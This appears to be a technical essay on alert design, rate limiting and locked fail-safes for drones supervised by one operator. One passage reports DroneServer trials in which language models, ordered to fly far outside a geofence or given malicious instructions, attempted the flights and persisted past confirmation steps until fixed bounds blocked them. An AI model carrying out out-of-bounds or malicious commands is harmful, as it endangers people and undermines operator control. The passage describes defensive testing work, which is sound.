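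The cockpit paper also expresses its break-even point as a sensitivity, d′, of 1.35. Sensitivity measures how far apart the scores for hazardous and safe situations are, in units of their spread, and does not depend on how common the hazard is. A detector with d′ = 1.35 and a neutral threshold gives 75% hits and 25% false alarms. In the river example, it would produce a false alarm every minute across the four drones. The river detector has a d′ of about 3.7, but most of its alerts are still false. An aid can therefore pass the break-even point in a laboratory, where experimenters usually make failures common, and be useless on a real mission.

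The break-even point should also vary with how well operators notice problems without the aid. Someone watching a single drone closely may notice most of them, so a mediocre aid adds little. An operator who is supervising four drones and answering a radio will miss more, and might benefit from the same aid.

People also don't adjust how much they depend on an aid very well. According to the cockpit paper, people with a highly reliable aid do better than they would alone, but not as well as if they had followed it completely. When reliability falls below the threshold, they may keep depending on the aid even though they would do better to ignore it. So designers can't count on operators to stop relying on a poor alert. Somebody has to track how many alerts turn out to be real, and change or remove those that do more harm than good.

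### Grades of urgency

A designer who has several kinds of alert can make some of them more intrusive than others. The American standards body RTCA does this in DO-365, its standard for detect-and-avoid systems, which help larger drones keep clear of other aircraft. It has three levels:

- A preventive alert means that the pilot should watch another aircraft but does not yet need to manoeuvre.
- A corrective alert means that the drone will need to manoeuvre to keep its distance, but the pilot normally has time to agree this with air traffic control.
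- A warning alert means that the pilot should manoeuvre immediately and inform the controller afterwards.

Each level corresponds to a different action, which makes the scheme easy to learn. Many systems instead grade alerts by how abnormal a reading is and leave the operator to work out what to do. For example, a river operator might see "battery 30%" in amber, when the useful message is that Drone 1 needs a replacement within four minutes.

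*Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) describes a graded scheme for a drone that films zebras, giraffes and wild horses. If the drone disturbs the animals too much, they run away and the recording loses its scientific value. The system therefore uses image recognition to estimate the share of animals with their heads up, a sign of vigilance, and compares it with a threshold set by the operator. The threshold is about 0.5 for herds that are used to people and about 0.2 for others.

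The indicator is green while the score is below half the threshold. It turns yellow silently when the score reaches half the threshold. When the score passes the threshold, the indicator turns red and chimes once, and if the score stays there for more than 10 seconds, a prompt starts flashing. The operator decides whether to pause, retreat or carry on.

With five zebras and a threshold of 0.3, one raised head gives a score of 0.2 and a yellow indicator, while two give 0.4 and a chime. Grazing animals look up regularly, so it makes sense that a single raised head produces no sound. But the scheme is coarse for a small herd, because misreading one animal can switch the indicator between yellow and red.

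To prevent false alarms, the system alerts the operator only after three video frames in a row are above the threshold, which takes a tenth of a second at 30 frames a second. An animal that the software misreads in one frame will probably look almost the same in the next two, so this should remove far fewer errors than three independent checks would.

Kline and colleagues tested the system on recordings of seven missions. The animals fled in four of them, and the software would have detected raised vigilance 22, 38, 53 and 91 seconds beforehand. Assuming that an operator would respond within five seconds, the researchers projected that 82.8% of the video would be usable, compared with 71.9% in the missions flown by hand.

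The scheme is a sensible starting point, but the evidence for it concerns the detector, not the alerts. No operator took part, so nobody knows whether people would notice the yellow indicator, find the chime annoying or respond within five seconds. Kline and colleagues acknowledge that recordings cannot show whether an earlier response would have stopped the animals from fleeing. They do not report how many alerts would have sounded without the animals fleeing afterwards, so readers cannot work out how often an alert would be correct.

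### Lead time

An alert is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. In the earlier time budget, a free operator needed 20 seconds to stop an action, and one who had just begun a 40-second call needed about a minute. All four wildlife warnings would have given the free operator enough time, but only the 91-second warning would have been long enough for the busy one.

Sending alerts earlier gives operators more time but makes the alerts less accurate, because the software has to predict further ahead. How much less accurate depends on the hazard. Software can estimate fairly well when a battery will run low, so a five-minute warning should rarely be wrong. Warning a minute ahead that a gust will push a drone into a canyon wall would produce many false alarms.

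One solution is to begin with a quiet notice and make it louder as the prediction becomes more certain. An operator with time to spare can deal with the problem early, and a busy one can wait for a louder notice. The notice must disappear when the danger has passed, or the screen will fill with old predictions.

### Grouping, evidence and confidence

People who defend airports and prisons against unwanted drones depend heavily on alerts. They have to tell drones from birds and ordinary aircraft, often within seconds, using radar, cameras and radio receivers whose readings may conflict. In *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) draw on trials of such systems to recommend combining alerts that belong to the same track or occur close together, and limiting repeated alerts.

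The system could group alerts in a similar way during the river search. If mist makes all four drones slow down and descend within ten seconds, the operator needs one alert about the mist, not four about speed. If Drones 1 and 2 both detect someone at nearly the same place, a single alert could show both pictures and prompt the operator to say whether they show the same person.

Grouping can also hide a separate problem. Suppose Drone 3 slows down because it loses satellite positioning just as the mist arrives. If the software adds it to the group, the operator will read "mist" and move on. The software should therefore group alerts by cause, not just by timing, and give a drone its own alert if its problem is different or more serious.

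Doroftei and colleagues also recommend that alerts show both severity (how bad the event would be) and confidence (how sure the software is). In their scheme, an alert stays unobtrusive if either is low. This would limit distractions, but it is questionable for very serious events that are uncertain. A 30% chance that a person is in the water deserves more of the operator's attention than a 95% chance that a hat is in the water. A better rule would weigh severity and confidence together, so that a serious enough event could trigger a prominent alert even at low confidence, clearly marked as uncertain.

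An alert can also include the evidence the operator needs to judge it. The counter-drone researchers propose a compact bundle of the latest camera picture, a short history of the track and any radio identification, and a single action that points a camera at the target. For a possible victim in the river, the alert could include the picture, its age, the position on the map and the time left before the drone acts.

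Evidence of this kind reduces the time operators spend on false alarms, but not the number of false alarms. If a picture lets the operator recognize a log in 5 seconds instead of 40, the 21 false alarms that come with each real alert take less than two minutes instead of 14. It may also help keep operators responding to alerts, because an operator who can check an alert quickly has less reason to ignore it. The software may select the picture in which the log looks most like a person, so the operator should be able to open the live view just as quickly. Explaining the drone's own decisions is a separate problem that belongs in the discussion of takeover.

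Doroftei and colleagues write that this kind of design had "clear, measurable impact", but they give no participant numbers or response times. Their paper is useful as experienced advice, but it cannot show how much each feature helps.

### Whether the operator has to acknowledge an alert

Some alerts stop by themselves, while others continue until the operator acknowledges them by pressing a button. The button press indicates to the system that someone has probably noticed the alert, and the designer can use it to measure how long this took. Doroftei and colleagues list this time as one of their main measures of an interface, separately from the time the operator needs to decide whether the threat is real.

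An operator can acknowledge an alert without understanding it. For example, an operator who hears three chimes in a row may silence them all to be able to think. Acknowledging an alert should therefore stop the sound but leave a mark on the screen until the problem is over. If the problem gets worse, the alert should sound again.

Dismissing an alert as false is a different decision and needs a separate button. The counter-drone researchers suggest recording why the operator dismissed it. In a river search, choosing between "log", "bird" and "already known" would take about a second, and the records would later show which detectors produce the false alarms. With a long form, a busy operator would pick the first option every time.

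If Drone 2 must wait for the operator to acknowledge an alert before leaving with a float, the operator's veto becomes a requirement for approval. To keep the veto, the designer can let the drone leave without acknowledgement and have the system make the alert more insistent or call a second person if the operator doesn't respond.

It is usually better not to make the operator acknowledge minor events. Confirming every routine battery change would add to the operator's work, and the operator would soon press the button automatically.

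### Sound

Operators' eyes are usually busy with maps and pictures, so an alert they can hear or feel should interfere less with their work. Graham and Cummings (2007), in *Assessing the Impact of Auditory Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, tested this with 44 military personnel and analyzed the results of 39. Each participant supervised one simulated armed drone in one 30-minute session and four in another. Participants had to correct drones that drifted off course or were going to arrive late at a target, and click a button whenever they heard the word "push" in recorded radio traffic.

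For each of the two problems, participants heard either a single beep or a continuous sound. The continuous sound for drifting changed as a drone moved further off course. The continuous sound for late arrivals was a steady chord that changed when a drone fell behind schedule. The researchers divided the participants into four groups, one for each combination of sounds.

People who heard the continuous drift sound corrected drifting drones faster than people who heard the beep. The group averages were all between about 9 and 12 seconds, so the gain was at most about three seconds. The continuous sound started to change before a drone had completely left its line, while the beep sounded only after it had, so part of the gain may come from the earlier warning rather than the continuous sound itself. The researchers also merged the four groups into two after seeing the results, which makes this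 finding somewhat less certain.

The results for late arrivals were less encouraging. The group that heard a continuous sound for drifting and a beep for late arrivals was the slowest, probably because the continuous sound drowned out the beep, which lasted about 18 milliseconds and did not repeat. The problem disappeared when both sounds were continuous. Sixteen participants asked for more than a simple beep, such as an alert that would last until they dealt with it.

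An alert that works well alone can fail when combined with another. For a drone over the river, the designer would need to test a chime together with the rescue boat's engine, the radio and every other sound the ground station makes. Many participants said they would not want to listen to continuous noise for hours, and some found it tiring after 30 minutes. Graham and Cummings suggest using continuous sounds only during short, risky parts of a mission.

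### Touch

Vibration and pressure avoid the problem of noise. Donmez, Graham and Cummings (2008), in *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, repeated the four-drone task with a vibrating wristband to signal drifting and an inflatable vest to signal late arrivals. Thirteen people took part, most of them from the researchers' own laboratory, and the analysis covers 12. Everyone tried two versions, one with continuous signals and one in which the wristband buzzed briefly when a drone was 10 degrees off course and the vest inflated for two seconds when a drone was going to be late.

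Participants corrected drifting drones 2.46 seconds faster with the continuous wristband, although most preferred the brief buzz. They responded to late arrivals 1.74 seconds faster with the brief inflation. The researchers therefore suggest continuous signals for problems that develop gradually and brief ones for events at a particular moment.

The finding about brief signals is weak. The researchers excluded five very slow responses to late arrivals (34 to 42 seconds), four of which came from the brief version. Including them would roughly cancel the brief version's advantage. They had reasons to exclude them, since the vest sometimes inflated slowly or not at all, and one participant could hardly feel it. But equipment also fails on real missions, and an operator who doesn't feel a two-second signal has no chance to notice it later, as they might with a continuous one.

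The experiment had no version without touch signals, so it can't show whether they helped. It did show that some participants relied on them, waiting for the vest or wristband before checking the screen, much as most participants in the audio experiment had waited for the sound. If the device had failed silently, they would have noticed the problem late or not at all. A wearable alert therefore needs a regular self-test, just as a radio link needs a heartbeat signal.

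In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), Wang, Xing and colleagues tested a vest with 40 vibration motors on 18 students and researchers. In each trial, a participant monitored one simulated car or drone while up to three others approached it. The position of each vibration on the body showed where a vehicle was coming from. Participants used the screens alone, the vest alone, or both, and then rated their situation awareness and workload.

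With the drone, the average awareness score was 16.0 using screens alone and 21.5 using either the vest alone or both. The vest made a smaller difference with the car. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three versions.

Surprisingly, people who could see nothing rated their awareness higher than people with four camera views. They may have known more, because the vest gave them each direction immediately, whereas people using the screens had to search for it. But they may also just have felt more certain. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which this type of rating followed people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. Participants reported how many vehicles had approached and from where, but the paper does not give the share of correct answers, which could have settled the question.

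The experiment found no evidence that the vest adds to workload, but with only 18 people it could easily have missed a small real increase. Average workload with the drone was 5.4 for screens alone and 5.8 for screens and vest.

For alerts, the main limitation is that a one-second tone announced the hazard in every version, so participants already knew something was happening. They also had as long as they liked to work out what it was. The vest may be a good way to show where a danger is, but the experiment did not test whether it would get the attention of an operator who was looking at another drone.

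A designer could still combine touch with the other channels without waiting for better evidence. On a noisy riverbank, the ground station might use the screen for routine notices, sound for possible victims, and a wristband only when a veto window is about to close. The operator would then know from the wristband alone that a decision was urgent, even over the noise of a passing boat.

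## Rate limiting: motion, commands and requests for attention

A rate limit caps how fast something may happen, and it can keep both the drones and their calls for attention at a pace one person can follow. The term covers three different caps. A cap on motion sets a drone's maximum speed in metres per second. A cap on commands limits the number of instructions over a period, and software refuses or delays any beyond the limit. A cap on requests limits how often the operator can be called on, and further calls have to wait. Without this cap, a wristband meant to buzz only for urgent decisions could buzz every minute and stop being useful.

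All three need exemptions, because a limit that slows down a dangerous action can also slow down the action that would prevent the harm.

### Motion

The distance a drone needs to stop, including what it covers before it begins to brake, is

d = vt + v²/2a,

where v is the speed, t the total delay before braking begins and a the deceleration. Suppose the operator is already watching the right drone. The picture is 1 second old, the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the command needs half a second to reach the aircraft, so t is 3 seconds. If the drone brakes at 5 metres per second every second, the distances are

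at 15 m/s: 45 + 22.5 = 67.5 metres,

at 5 m/s: 15 + 2.5 = 17.5 metres.

The drone covers most of its stopping distance during the delay before it brakes, two-thirds at 15 m/s and six-sevenths at 5 m/s. A quicker response would therefore help more than stronger brakes.

A lower speed also gives the operator more time to intervene. In the earlier time budget, an operator who was free but not yet looking at the drone needed 18 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and decide. The command adds half a second, so the operator's response would have to begin 300 metres before an obstacle at 15 m/s, but only 95 metres before it at 5 m/s. If a cable across the river appears on the camera 100 metres ahead, the operator can prevent a collision at 5 m/s but not at 15 m/s.

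Software can use the same formula to choose a speed limit. If mist lets the drone see only 30 metres ahead, the highest speed at which it can still stop in time is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at,

which is about 7.9 m/s with the values above.

A low speed limit slows the search. A drone takes ten minutes to cover a 3-kilometre stretch of river at 5 m/s, compared with three minutes and 20 seconds at 15 m/s, and ten minutes could be too long for someone in cold water. A designer can avoid some of this delay by applying the low limit only near canyon walls, other drones and the rescue boat.

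Designers also limit acceleration, mainly to keep the aircraft from tilting sharply and blurring its pictures. If a limit of 2 m/s² applied to braking as well, the drone would need 101 metres to stop from 15 m/s instead of 67.5. Designers can also limit how quickly the command itself changes. For example, software might let a braking command build up to full strength over one second. A corrupted message or a slip of the thumb would then usually end before it had much effect, but a real emergency stop from 15 m/s would take about 7 metres more. Emergency braking therefore has to be exempt from both limits.

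The speed limit needs an exemption for wind. A drone limited to 5 m/s through the air would drift backwards at 3 m/s if it tried to return home against an 8 m/s wind. The software should either limit speed over the ground instead or lift the limit when the drone has to return.

Even a low speed limit may not give a person enough time to intervene. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) let language models command real drones at up to 2 m/s in a 20-foot (6-metre) netted cage. With a delay of 3 seconds, a drone at that speed would need 6.4 metres to stop, more than the cage allowed. They also relied on the net, a geofence just inside it, and a safety pilot with a separate radio.

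### Commands

Small commands can add up, as in the design by Nelson and colleagues, where ten requests can move a drone 10 metres. If the software accepted only one request every two seconds, the move would take about 20 seconds, and someone would have a fair chance of noticing.

Rate limiting, which engineers also call throttling, often works by giving each sender a small stock of permits. Each command uses one permit, and the sender receives a new permit at fixed intervals. For example, with a stock of five and a new permit every ten seconds, a sender can issue five commands at once but can average only six a minute over a longer period.

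The designer has to decide whether the software refuses commands that exceed the rate limit or holds them until the limit allows them. Refusing is usually safer for movement commands. If "move five metres left" has been waiting for 20 seconds, the drone may have already passed the branch it was meant to avoid and have another one on its left.

A cool-down is a minimum wait before an action can be repeated. It suits decisions that software might keep reversing. When several search strategies are almost equally likely, tiny changes in the estimates could send a drone back and forth between the trails and the shore, wasting its battery. A five-minute cool-down would prevent this, but a drone should be able to override it for an important event, such as a sighting.

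A confirmation step requires the sender to repeat a command, usually after seeing a description of its consequences. This slows the sender slightly but gives them a second chance to catch a mistake.

DroneServer, which Ramos Silva and Burke built at the University of California, Irvine, combines throttling and confirmation with fixed limits. A person describes a mission in ordinary language, a large language model turns it into commands such as "take off" or "fly to this point", and DroneServer passes them to the autopilot. Because the model may make things up or follow malicious instructions, the researchers treat it as an untrusted commander. The server checks every command in the same order:

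1. Has the sender proved its identity?
2. What state is the drone in?
3. How critical is the command?
4. May this sender give commands of this kind?
5. Has the sender exceeded the rate limit?
6. If the command is critical, has the sender confirmed it?
7. Are the height, speed and coordinates within fixed bounds?
8. Does the command respect the geofence?
9. Do the other preconditions for the command hold?

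The server carries out a command only if the command passes all of these checks, and it logs every decision. When it refuses a command, it reports the rule behind the refusal and a possible remedy. If a check malfunctions, the server blocks the command.

The throttle comes before the bounds and the geofence, so a model that keeps sending impossible commands may hit the throttle first. If those commands count towards the limit, they could also use up the permits the model needs for a sensible command, which would be dangerous if that command were "land". DroneServer therefore exempts "land" and "return to launch" from both throttling and confirmation when they come through its emergency stop. Both also remain available when information about the drone is missing or out of date, although the server then refuses take-offs and new destinations.

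Cutting the motors is not exempt, because the drone would fall on whatever was below it. DroneServer's emergency stop could originally cut them without confirmation, even though a separate command with the same effect required it. Ramos Silva and Burke have since made both commands require confirmation. Exemptions should depend on what the drone will do, whichever command causes it. The safety pilot's radio switch bypasses the server, so confirmation does not delay a pilot who must bring the drone down immediately.

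The checks had a median delay of 0.12 milliseconds across 80,551 calls in simulation. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers about 2 millimetres in that time. By comparison, the median time for a model to send a command and receive a reply was 211 milliseconds with one type of autopilot and 377 with the other.

In 110 simulated trials, 11 language model configurations were ordered to fly a drone 50 kilometres north, far beyond the geofence. The model declined in 48 trials and attempted the flight in the other 62. The server blocked every attempt, so no drone left the permitted area. This is good evidence that the geofence check works for an order like that one, but the trials did not test the throttle. The evidence is also weaker than 62 different attempts would provide, because every attempt followed the same order and ordinary software usually treats similar requests alike.

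The researchers separately tested the throttle on 29 simulated attacks and errors they had written themselves, and the server handled all 29 as they had specified. They acknowledge that such a test can cover only the attacks they thought of.

In trials with malicious instructions, confirmation did not always stop a persistent model, but the fixed bounds did. Confirmation is therefore better at catching mistakes than at restraining a persistent sender. Designers should use fixed bounds to rule out actions that must never happen.

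The same experiments suggest that simply telling the model to pace itself would not work. In one task, the models had to hold the drone in the air for about ten seconds. Only 26 of the 110 simulated flights came within two seconds of that, and the holds lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. The models had no clock and no command for waiting. The software that enforces a cool-down therefore needs to track the time itself.

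The largest group of failures, 20 out of 123, occurred because a model sent its next command without checking that the drone had reached the previous point. The server had confirmed only that the drone had accepted the earlier command. A limit of one command every ten seconds would not prevent this if the flight took a minute. Software could instead refuse a new destination until the drone reached the last one, as long as it still allowed "hold", "land", "return" and a deliberate change of plan.

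### Requests for attention

With four drones over the river, calls wait 80 seconds on average in the queue model, which is too long for some of them. Software can reorder the calls to the operator, bundle them, or hold some back.

A priority queue moves urgent calls ahead of the others. If a quarter of the calls are urgent, the same queue model gives these average waits:

| How the operator takes calls | Urgent calls | Other calls |
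|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 80 s | 80 s |
| Urgent calls go next | 32 s | 96 s |
| Urgent calls interrupt the current one | 8 s | 104 s |

Interrupting the operator looks very attractive in this model, partly because the model omits the time needed to resume a half-finished decision. In practice, the operator would have to look at the pictures again and recall the question.

The benefit also shrinks if designers label too many calls as urgent. If three-quarters of calls were urgent and were answered before the rest, they would still wait 53 seconds on average, and the rest would wait 160. A call's priority should rise the longer it waits. Otherwise a routine question about a battery could stay at the back of the queue until it became an emergency.

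Batching collects requests that can wait and presents them together. Suppose the operator spends 10 of the 40 seconds in each call finding the right drone and recalling what it was doing. Four similar questions about the same stretch of river would take 160 seconds separately but 130 seconds as a batch, because the operator would do this only once. If a batch arrives every five minutes, however, questions wait an average of two and a half minutes before the operator sees them, which is acceptable for a routine equipment check but not for a float.

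Software can also decide when to release the next task according to how busy the operator has recently been. Ketan Savla and Emilio Frazzoli analysed this idea mathematically in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2010). They describe the operator's recent load by a number x between 0 and 1, which changes according to

dx/dt = (b − x)/τ.

Here b is 1 while the operator is working on a task and 0 otherwise, so x rises during work and falls during breaks. The constant τ sets how quickly the effect of earlier work fades. The time needed for a task depends on x, and is longest when the operator has had very little to do or far too much, and shortest in between.

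Savla and Frazzoli's rule releases a task only when x is below a threshold. They proved that, in this model, no other release rule could keep up with a higher rate of incoming tasks. Holding work back from an idle operator can therefore increase the total work done, because a less tired operator completes each task faster.

Suppose, for illustration, that τ is 300 seconds and the threshold is 0.6. An operator who starts a 40-second call with x at 0.6 finishes it with x at 0.65. The software then waits 24 seconds for x to drop back to 0.6 before it releases the next call. The operator works for 40 seconds out of every 64, or 62.5% of the time.

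The proof assumes identical tasks that arrive at regular intervals, and it covers keeping the queue under control, not meeting deadlines. In the float delivery, the operator has to start on the call within 70 seconds, and a 24-second break would use up a third of that, so urgent calls would have to be exempt. The software also has to detect when the operator is working, because someone who is thinking may look idle in the logs and would get another call in the middle of a task.

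### Six drones and one call a minute

A simpler cap admits a fixed number of calls. Six river drones produce 1.5 calls a minute, too many for one operator. If the software admits only one call a minute, the operator's utilisation falls to 0.67, the same as with four drones.

If the drones kept flying and running into new situations, the calls over the cap would build up to about 30 after an hour. The cap works only if a waiting drone stops producing new calls, for instance by hovering until the operator answers.

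Six drones under this cap would get no more searching done than four drones that never stopped searching. Each drone gets one call every six minutes. In that time it searches for 240 seconds, spends 40 seconds with the operator and waits for the other 80, so on average only four of the six are searching at any moment. A drone with an endurance of 40 minutes would spend almost nine minutes of each flight waiting. The extra two drones may still be useful as replacements when batteries run low, but they speed up the search less than one would expect from two more drones.

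A drone also has to be safe while it waits for an operator to answer. Hovering is fine in calm air with a well-charged battery, but not under a canyon wall where satellite positioning is poor. A drone tracking a swimmer should keep tracking while it waits, because the current would carry the person out of view if the drone stopped. A drone with a nearly empty battery should return without waiting.

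A cap on requests can also take away the operator's chance to veto an action. Suppose Drone 2 sets off with a float, and the software holds back the notice for 80 seconds because the operator has already had a call that minute. The flight takes 90 seconds, which leaves the operator 10 seconds for a response that takes 20. If software delays a notice, it must also delay the action, or at least the part that can't be undone. If the action can't wait, the notice has to be exempt from the cap.

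### Alarm rates in control rooms

Operators in refineries and chemical plants have long faced too many alarms, and their industry has published guidance on acceptable rates. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, considers an average of one alarm every ten minutes very likely to be acceptable during steady operation, one every five minutes manageable, and more than one a minute very likely to be unacceptable. The American standard ISA-18.2 gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage.

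By these figures, one call a minute is borderline unacceptable, although it leaves the river operator free a third of the time. If calls arrive at random, about 42% of ten-minute periods will contain more than ten.

Refinery alarms are only roughly comparable to the river calls. A refinery alarm may take several minutes to diagnose, and the operator also has to run the plant between alarms. For many of the river calls, the operator only has to decide whether a picture shows a person. The alarm figures also come more from industry experience than from controlled experiments. They are still a good reason to doubt that a utilisation of 0.67 is comfortable, because the river operator also has work to do between calls.

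The guidance sets a target for the people who design and maintain the alarms. It doesn't call for discarding the eleventh alarm in a ten-minute period, which might report a fire. When a plant exceeds the target, engineers look for the few sources that produce most of the alarms, then repair, merge or remove them. A drone team could do the same with its calls, and could also fly fewer drones.

### Whether one loss should stop later flights

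Software can also cut a rate to zero after something goes wrong. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. Skores (2025), in *Two Amazon delivery drones crash into crane in Arizona*, reports that the drones weighed more than 80 pounds (36 kilograms) each and that the FAA had approved the model for flights beyond the operator's sight.

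The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has established the sequence of events. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records, gives these times for the morning and the first drone:

- At about 06:58, Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from a rooftop and saw no obstructions.
- Between 07:30 and 08:00, a construction crew put up a mobile crane about 1.25 miles (2 kilometres) from the delivery centre.
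- At 09:47:24, the first drone departed.
- At 09:49:03, its data stopped at a height of about 200 feet (60 metres), roughly 150 feet west of the crane.

According to NTSB Reports, the second drone departed at 09:56:25 and contact with it ended at 09:58:08. The crane operator had felt the first impact, stopped work and was investigating when the second drone struck.

Amazon's crews normally scanned the area twice a day, in the morning and around midday. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that the crane went up after the morning scan. It could have stood there for about four hours before the next scan was due.

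The second drone took off seven minutes and 22 seconds after the first one's data stopped, far longer than the 20 seconds a free operator needs in the earlier time budget. But the NTSB's published accounts don't establish that a supervisor ignored a warning. They give no probable cause, and they don't state when anyone at Amazon learned that the data had stopped or what staff there thought had happened.

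Judging by the times, a five-minute cool-down after the loss of data would have made no difference, because it would have ended more than two minutes before the second take-off. Requiring a person to find out why the data stopped would have kept the second drone on the ground until they did. After an unexplained loss, flights should therefore resume only once someone has explained the loss or checked the route, not just because time has passed.

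The main objection is that data can stop for harmless reasons, such as a radio fault, and each hold would delay deliveries. Suppose a delivery centre makes 200 flights a day, one flight in 1,000 loses its data for a harmless reason, and clearing each hold takes half an hour. The centre would stop flying for half an hour about every five days, an average of six minutes a day. These figures are invented, but a parcel service could probably accept that much delay to avoid sending a second heavy drone into the same obstacle.

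Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries on the Thursday, the day after both drones crashed, and planned to resume them on the Friday, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. Amazon said it was confident that neither the drones nor their supporting technology was at fault, and that it had added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. More inspections would shorten the time a new crane goes unnoticed, but they would not stop a second drone from following the first into an obstacle that appeared between inspections.

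A full stop would be much harder to justify during the river search. If Drone 1 disappears near a canyon wall, grounding the other three would stop the search for the missing person. The software could instead keep the others away from Drone 1's last position until the operator has looked at its final pictures. How many drones to hold depends on how many the same hazard could affect. An obstacle endangers only the drones that pass it, but a faulty map or software update could endanger them all.

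Holding drones on the ground is also easier than stopping them in the air. At a drone show in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024, the pilot continued the performance after losing control of 43 drones. One of the show's drones hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. According to the NTSB's final report, as described in Fox 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the flight area was 59 feet (18 metres) out of position and the pilot had not updated the geofence before take-off. The pilot told investigators that intervening during the malfunction could have created further hazards. He also said another five or ten minutes with his checklist might have made the difference.

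A hold before take-off would have given him those minutes at little risk to anyone. But a pilot with a waiting crowd, or a dispatcher with a backlog of parcels, has a strong incentive to end a hold early. If one click clears it, the hold may last no longer than a short cool-down. The software could require the person to record what they checked, such as the drone's last pictures or a fresh view of the route, before it allows the next departure.

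## Locked safety modes: what cannot be switched off, and by whom

A hold that one click can clear protects against little more than haste. A locked safety mode is harder to leave. It is a protective state or limit that the drone's own software, and sometimes the operator, cannot cancel until stated conditions are met. Four questions describe any such lock:

1. What triggers it?
2. What does the drone then do?
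3. Who may cancel it?
4. What releases it?

For the delivery drones in Arizona, a useful lock would have engaged after an unexplained loss of data and kept later drones on the ground until a recorded check of the route released it. Dispatchers would not have been able to simply dismiss it.

Some locks restrict only the drone's software, not its operator. In the design by Cleland-Huang and colleagues, for example, a drone cannot enter prohibited airspace unless the operator approves the flight. *SwarmNxt* (Toumieh, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) describes a research swarm in which each drone runs a separate safety program. If the drone leaves a set zone or its position estimate becomes too uncertain, the program orders a landing, whatever route the planning software has planned.

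Some safety modes are locked against the operator as well as the software. The case for locking out the operator is weaker, because operators often step in when the software is wrong. Such a lock makes most sense where the software has a reliable measurement and the operator could not improve the outcome. One example is a lock that blocks an automatic flight home when the drone can no longer determine its position.

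On many drones, the operator cancels a protective response by changing the flight mode, and the mission software can also ask the autopilot for a new mode. If the autopilot treats both requests alike, the software can cancel a response that only the operator was meant to cancel. To prevent this, the designer has to block or filter mode changes that come from the mission software.

### The fail-safes in two common autopilots

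PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots that many drone builders use, have fail-safes that respond automatically to faults such as a lost link or a low battery. Whoever sets up the drone chooses most of these responses before the flight and can turn many of them off, so that person has more control over which fail-safes are locked than the operator does during the flight.

ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* covers loss of contact with the ground control station. By default, the autopilot reacts after five seconds without a heartbeat. It can return to launch, retrace its outward path, brake, land, or continue if it is flying a planned mission. The fail-safe stays inactive if no ground station ever connected. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a similar choice of actions, with an adjustable timeout.

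For most faults, PX4 first puts the drone into a hold for a set number of seconds, so that the operator can notice the problem and override the response. A five-second veto window would be far too short for the operator in the earlier time budget. During the hold, the operator can override the response by switching modes, but not by moving the control sticks. If the ground link has failed, an operator without a second radio can't override it at all, and the hold only gives the link time to recover.

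**Low battery.** ArduPilot reacts when the voltage stays below a threshold for ten seconds or the remaining charge drops below a reserve. ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* suggests a reserve of 20% and recommends return to launch. A second, lower threshold can trigger a landing. PX4's recommended setting also makes the drone return at one battery level and land at a lower one, but adds a return that depends on distance.

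PX4 compares the estimated time to fly home, plus a margin, with the estimated flight time remaining, because the charge a drone needs to return depends on its distance from home. For example, a drone with an endurance of 40 minutes has six minutes left at 15% charge, enough to fly 4.3 kilometres at 12 metres per second. It would not get home from 5 kilometres away, but from 500 metres away it would arrive with more than five minutes to spare, which it could have spent over the victim.

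If nobody has entered the battery's capacity, PX4 may have no estimate of the remaining time. The distance-based return then never triggers, and PX4 doesn't warn anyone that it is inactive. Only the fixed levels still protect the drone.

A drone that loses satellite positioning may be unable to return home. In an autonomous mode, PX4 tries to return the drone, lands it if there is too little position data to return, and simply descends if there is no usable position at all. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, named after the filter that estimates the drone's position, lands the drone by default, though the pilot can still tilt it to steer on the way down. A drone already under manual control stays under manual control, but the pilot cannot switch it to an autonomous mode until the fault clears, which is one of the few real locks against the operator.

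ArduPilot can also fly a drone home by dead reckoning, estimating its position from speed, direction and elapsed time. According to ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe*, the drone keeps flying normally for 7 to 10 seconds after losing satellite positioning, then turns for home. If it has not arrived within a set time, it lands.

PX4's ordinary geofence acts only after the drone has crossed it. The development version adds a second boundary inside the first. The drone might hold position when it crosses the inner boundary and shut down when it crosses the outer one. The gap between them must be at least the braking distance, which was 22.5 metres for the drone flying at 15 metres per second in the earlier example. PX4 advises a wider gap to allow for tailwind, position errors and the time braking takes to build up. An automatic fence avoids the other 45 metres that the drone in the example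 travelled before its operator's command took effect.

PX4 also rejects a mission in advance if any leg comes too close to the outer fence, and it refuses commands to fly to a single point beyond the inner fence. For these commands it checks only the destination, so the path there could still cross a forbidden area.

| Trigger | PX4 | ArduPilot (multicopters) | If the fault clears |
|---|---|---|---|
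| Ground station lost | A chosen response, from hold to termination, after a timeout | A chosen response after 5 seconds by default | ArduPilot stays in the new mode |
| Low battery | Recommended: return, then land at a lower level | Recommended: return; a second threshold can order a landing | PX4's distance-based return continues; ArduPilot's fail-safe cannot reset in flight |
| Position lost in an autonomous mode | Return if possible, otherwise land, otherwise descend | Land by default, or return by dead reckoning | ArduPilot's dead-reckoning return continues |
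| Geofence crossed | A chosen response, from warning to termination | A chosen response, which can repeat 20 metres further out | PX4's inner fence acts again at the next crossing |

### Which response wins

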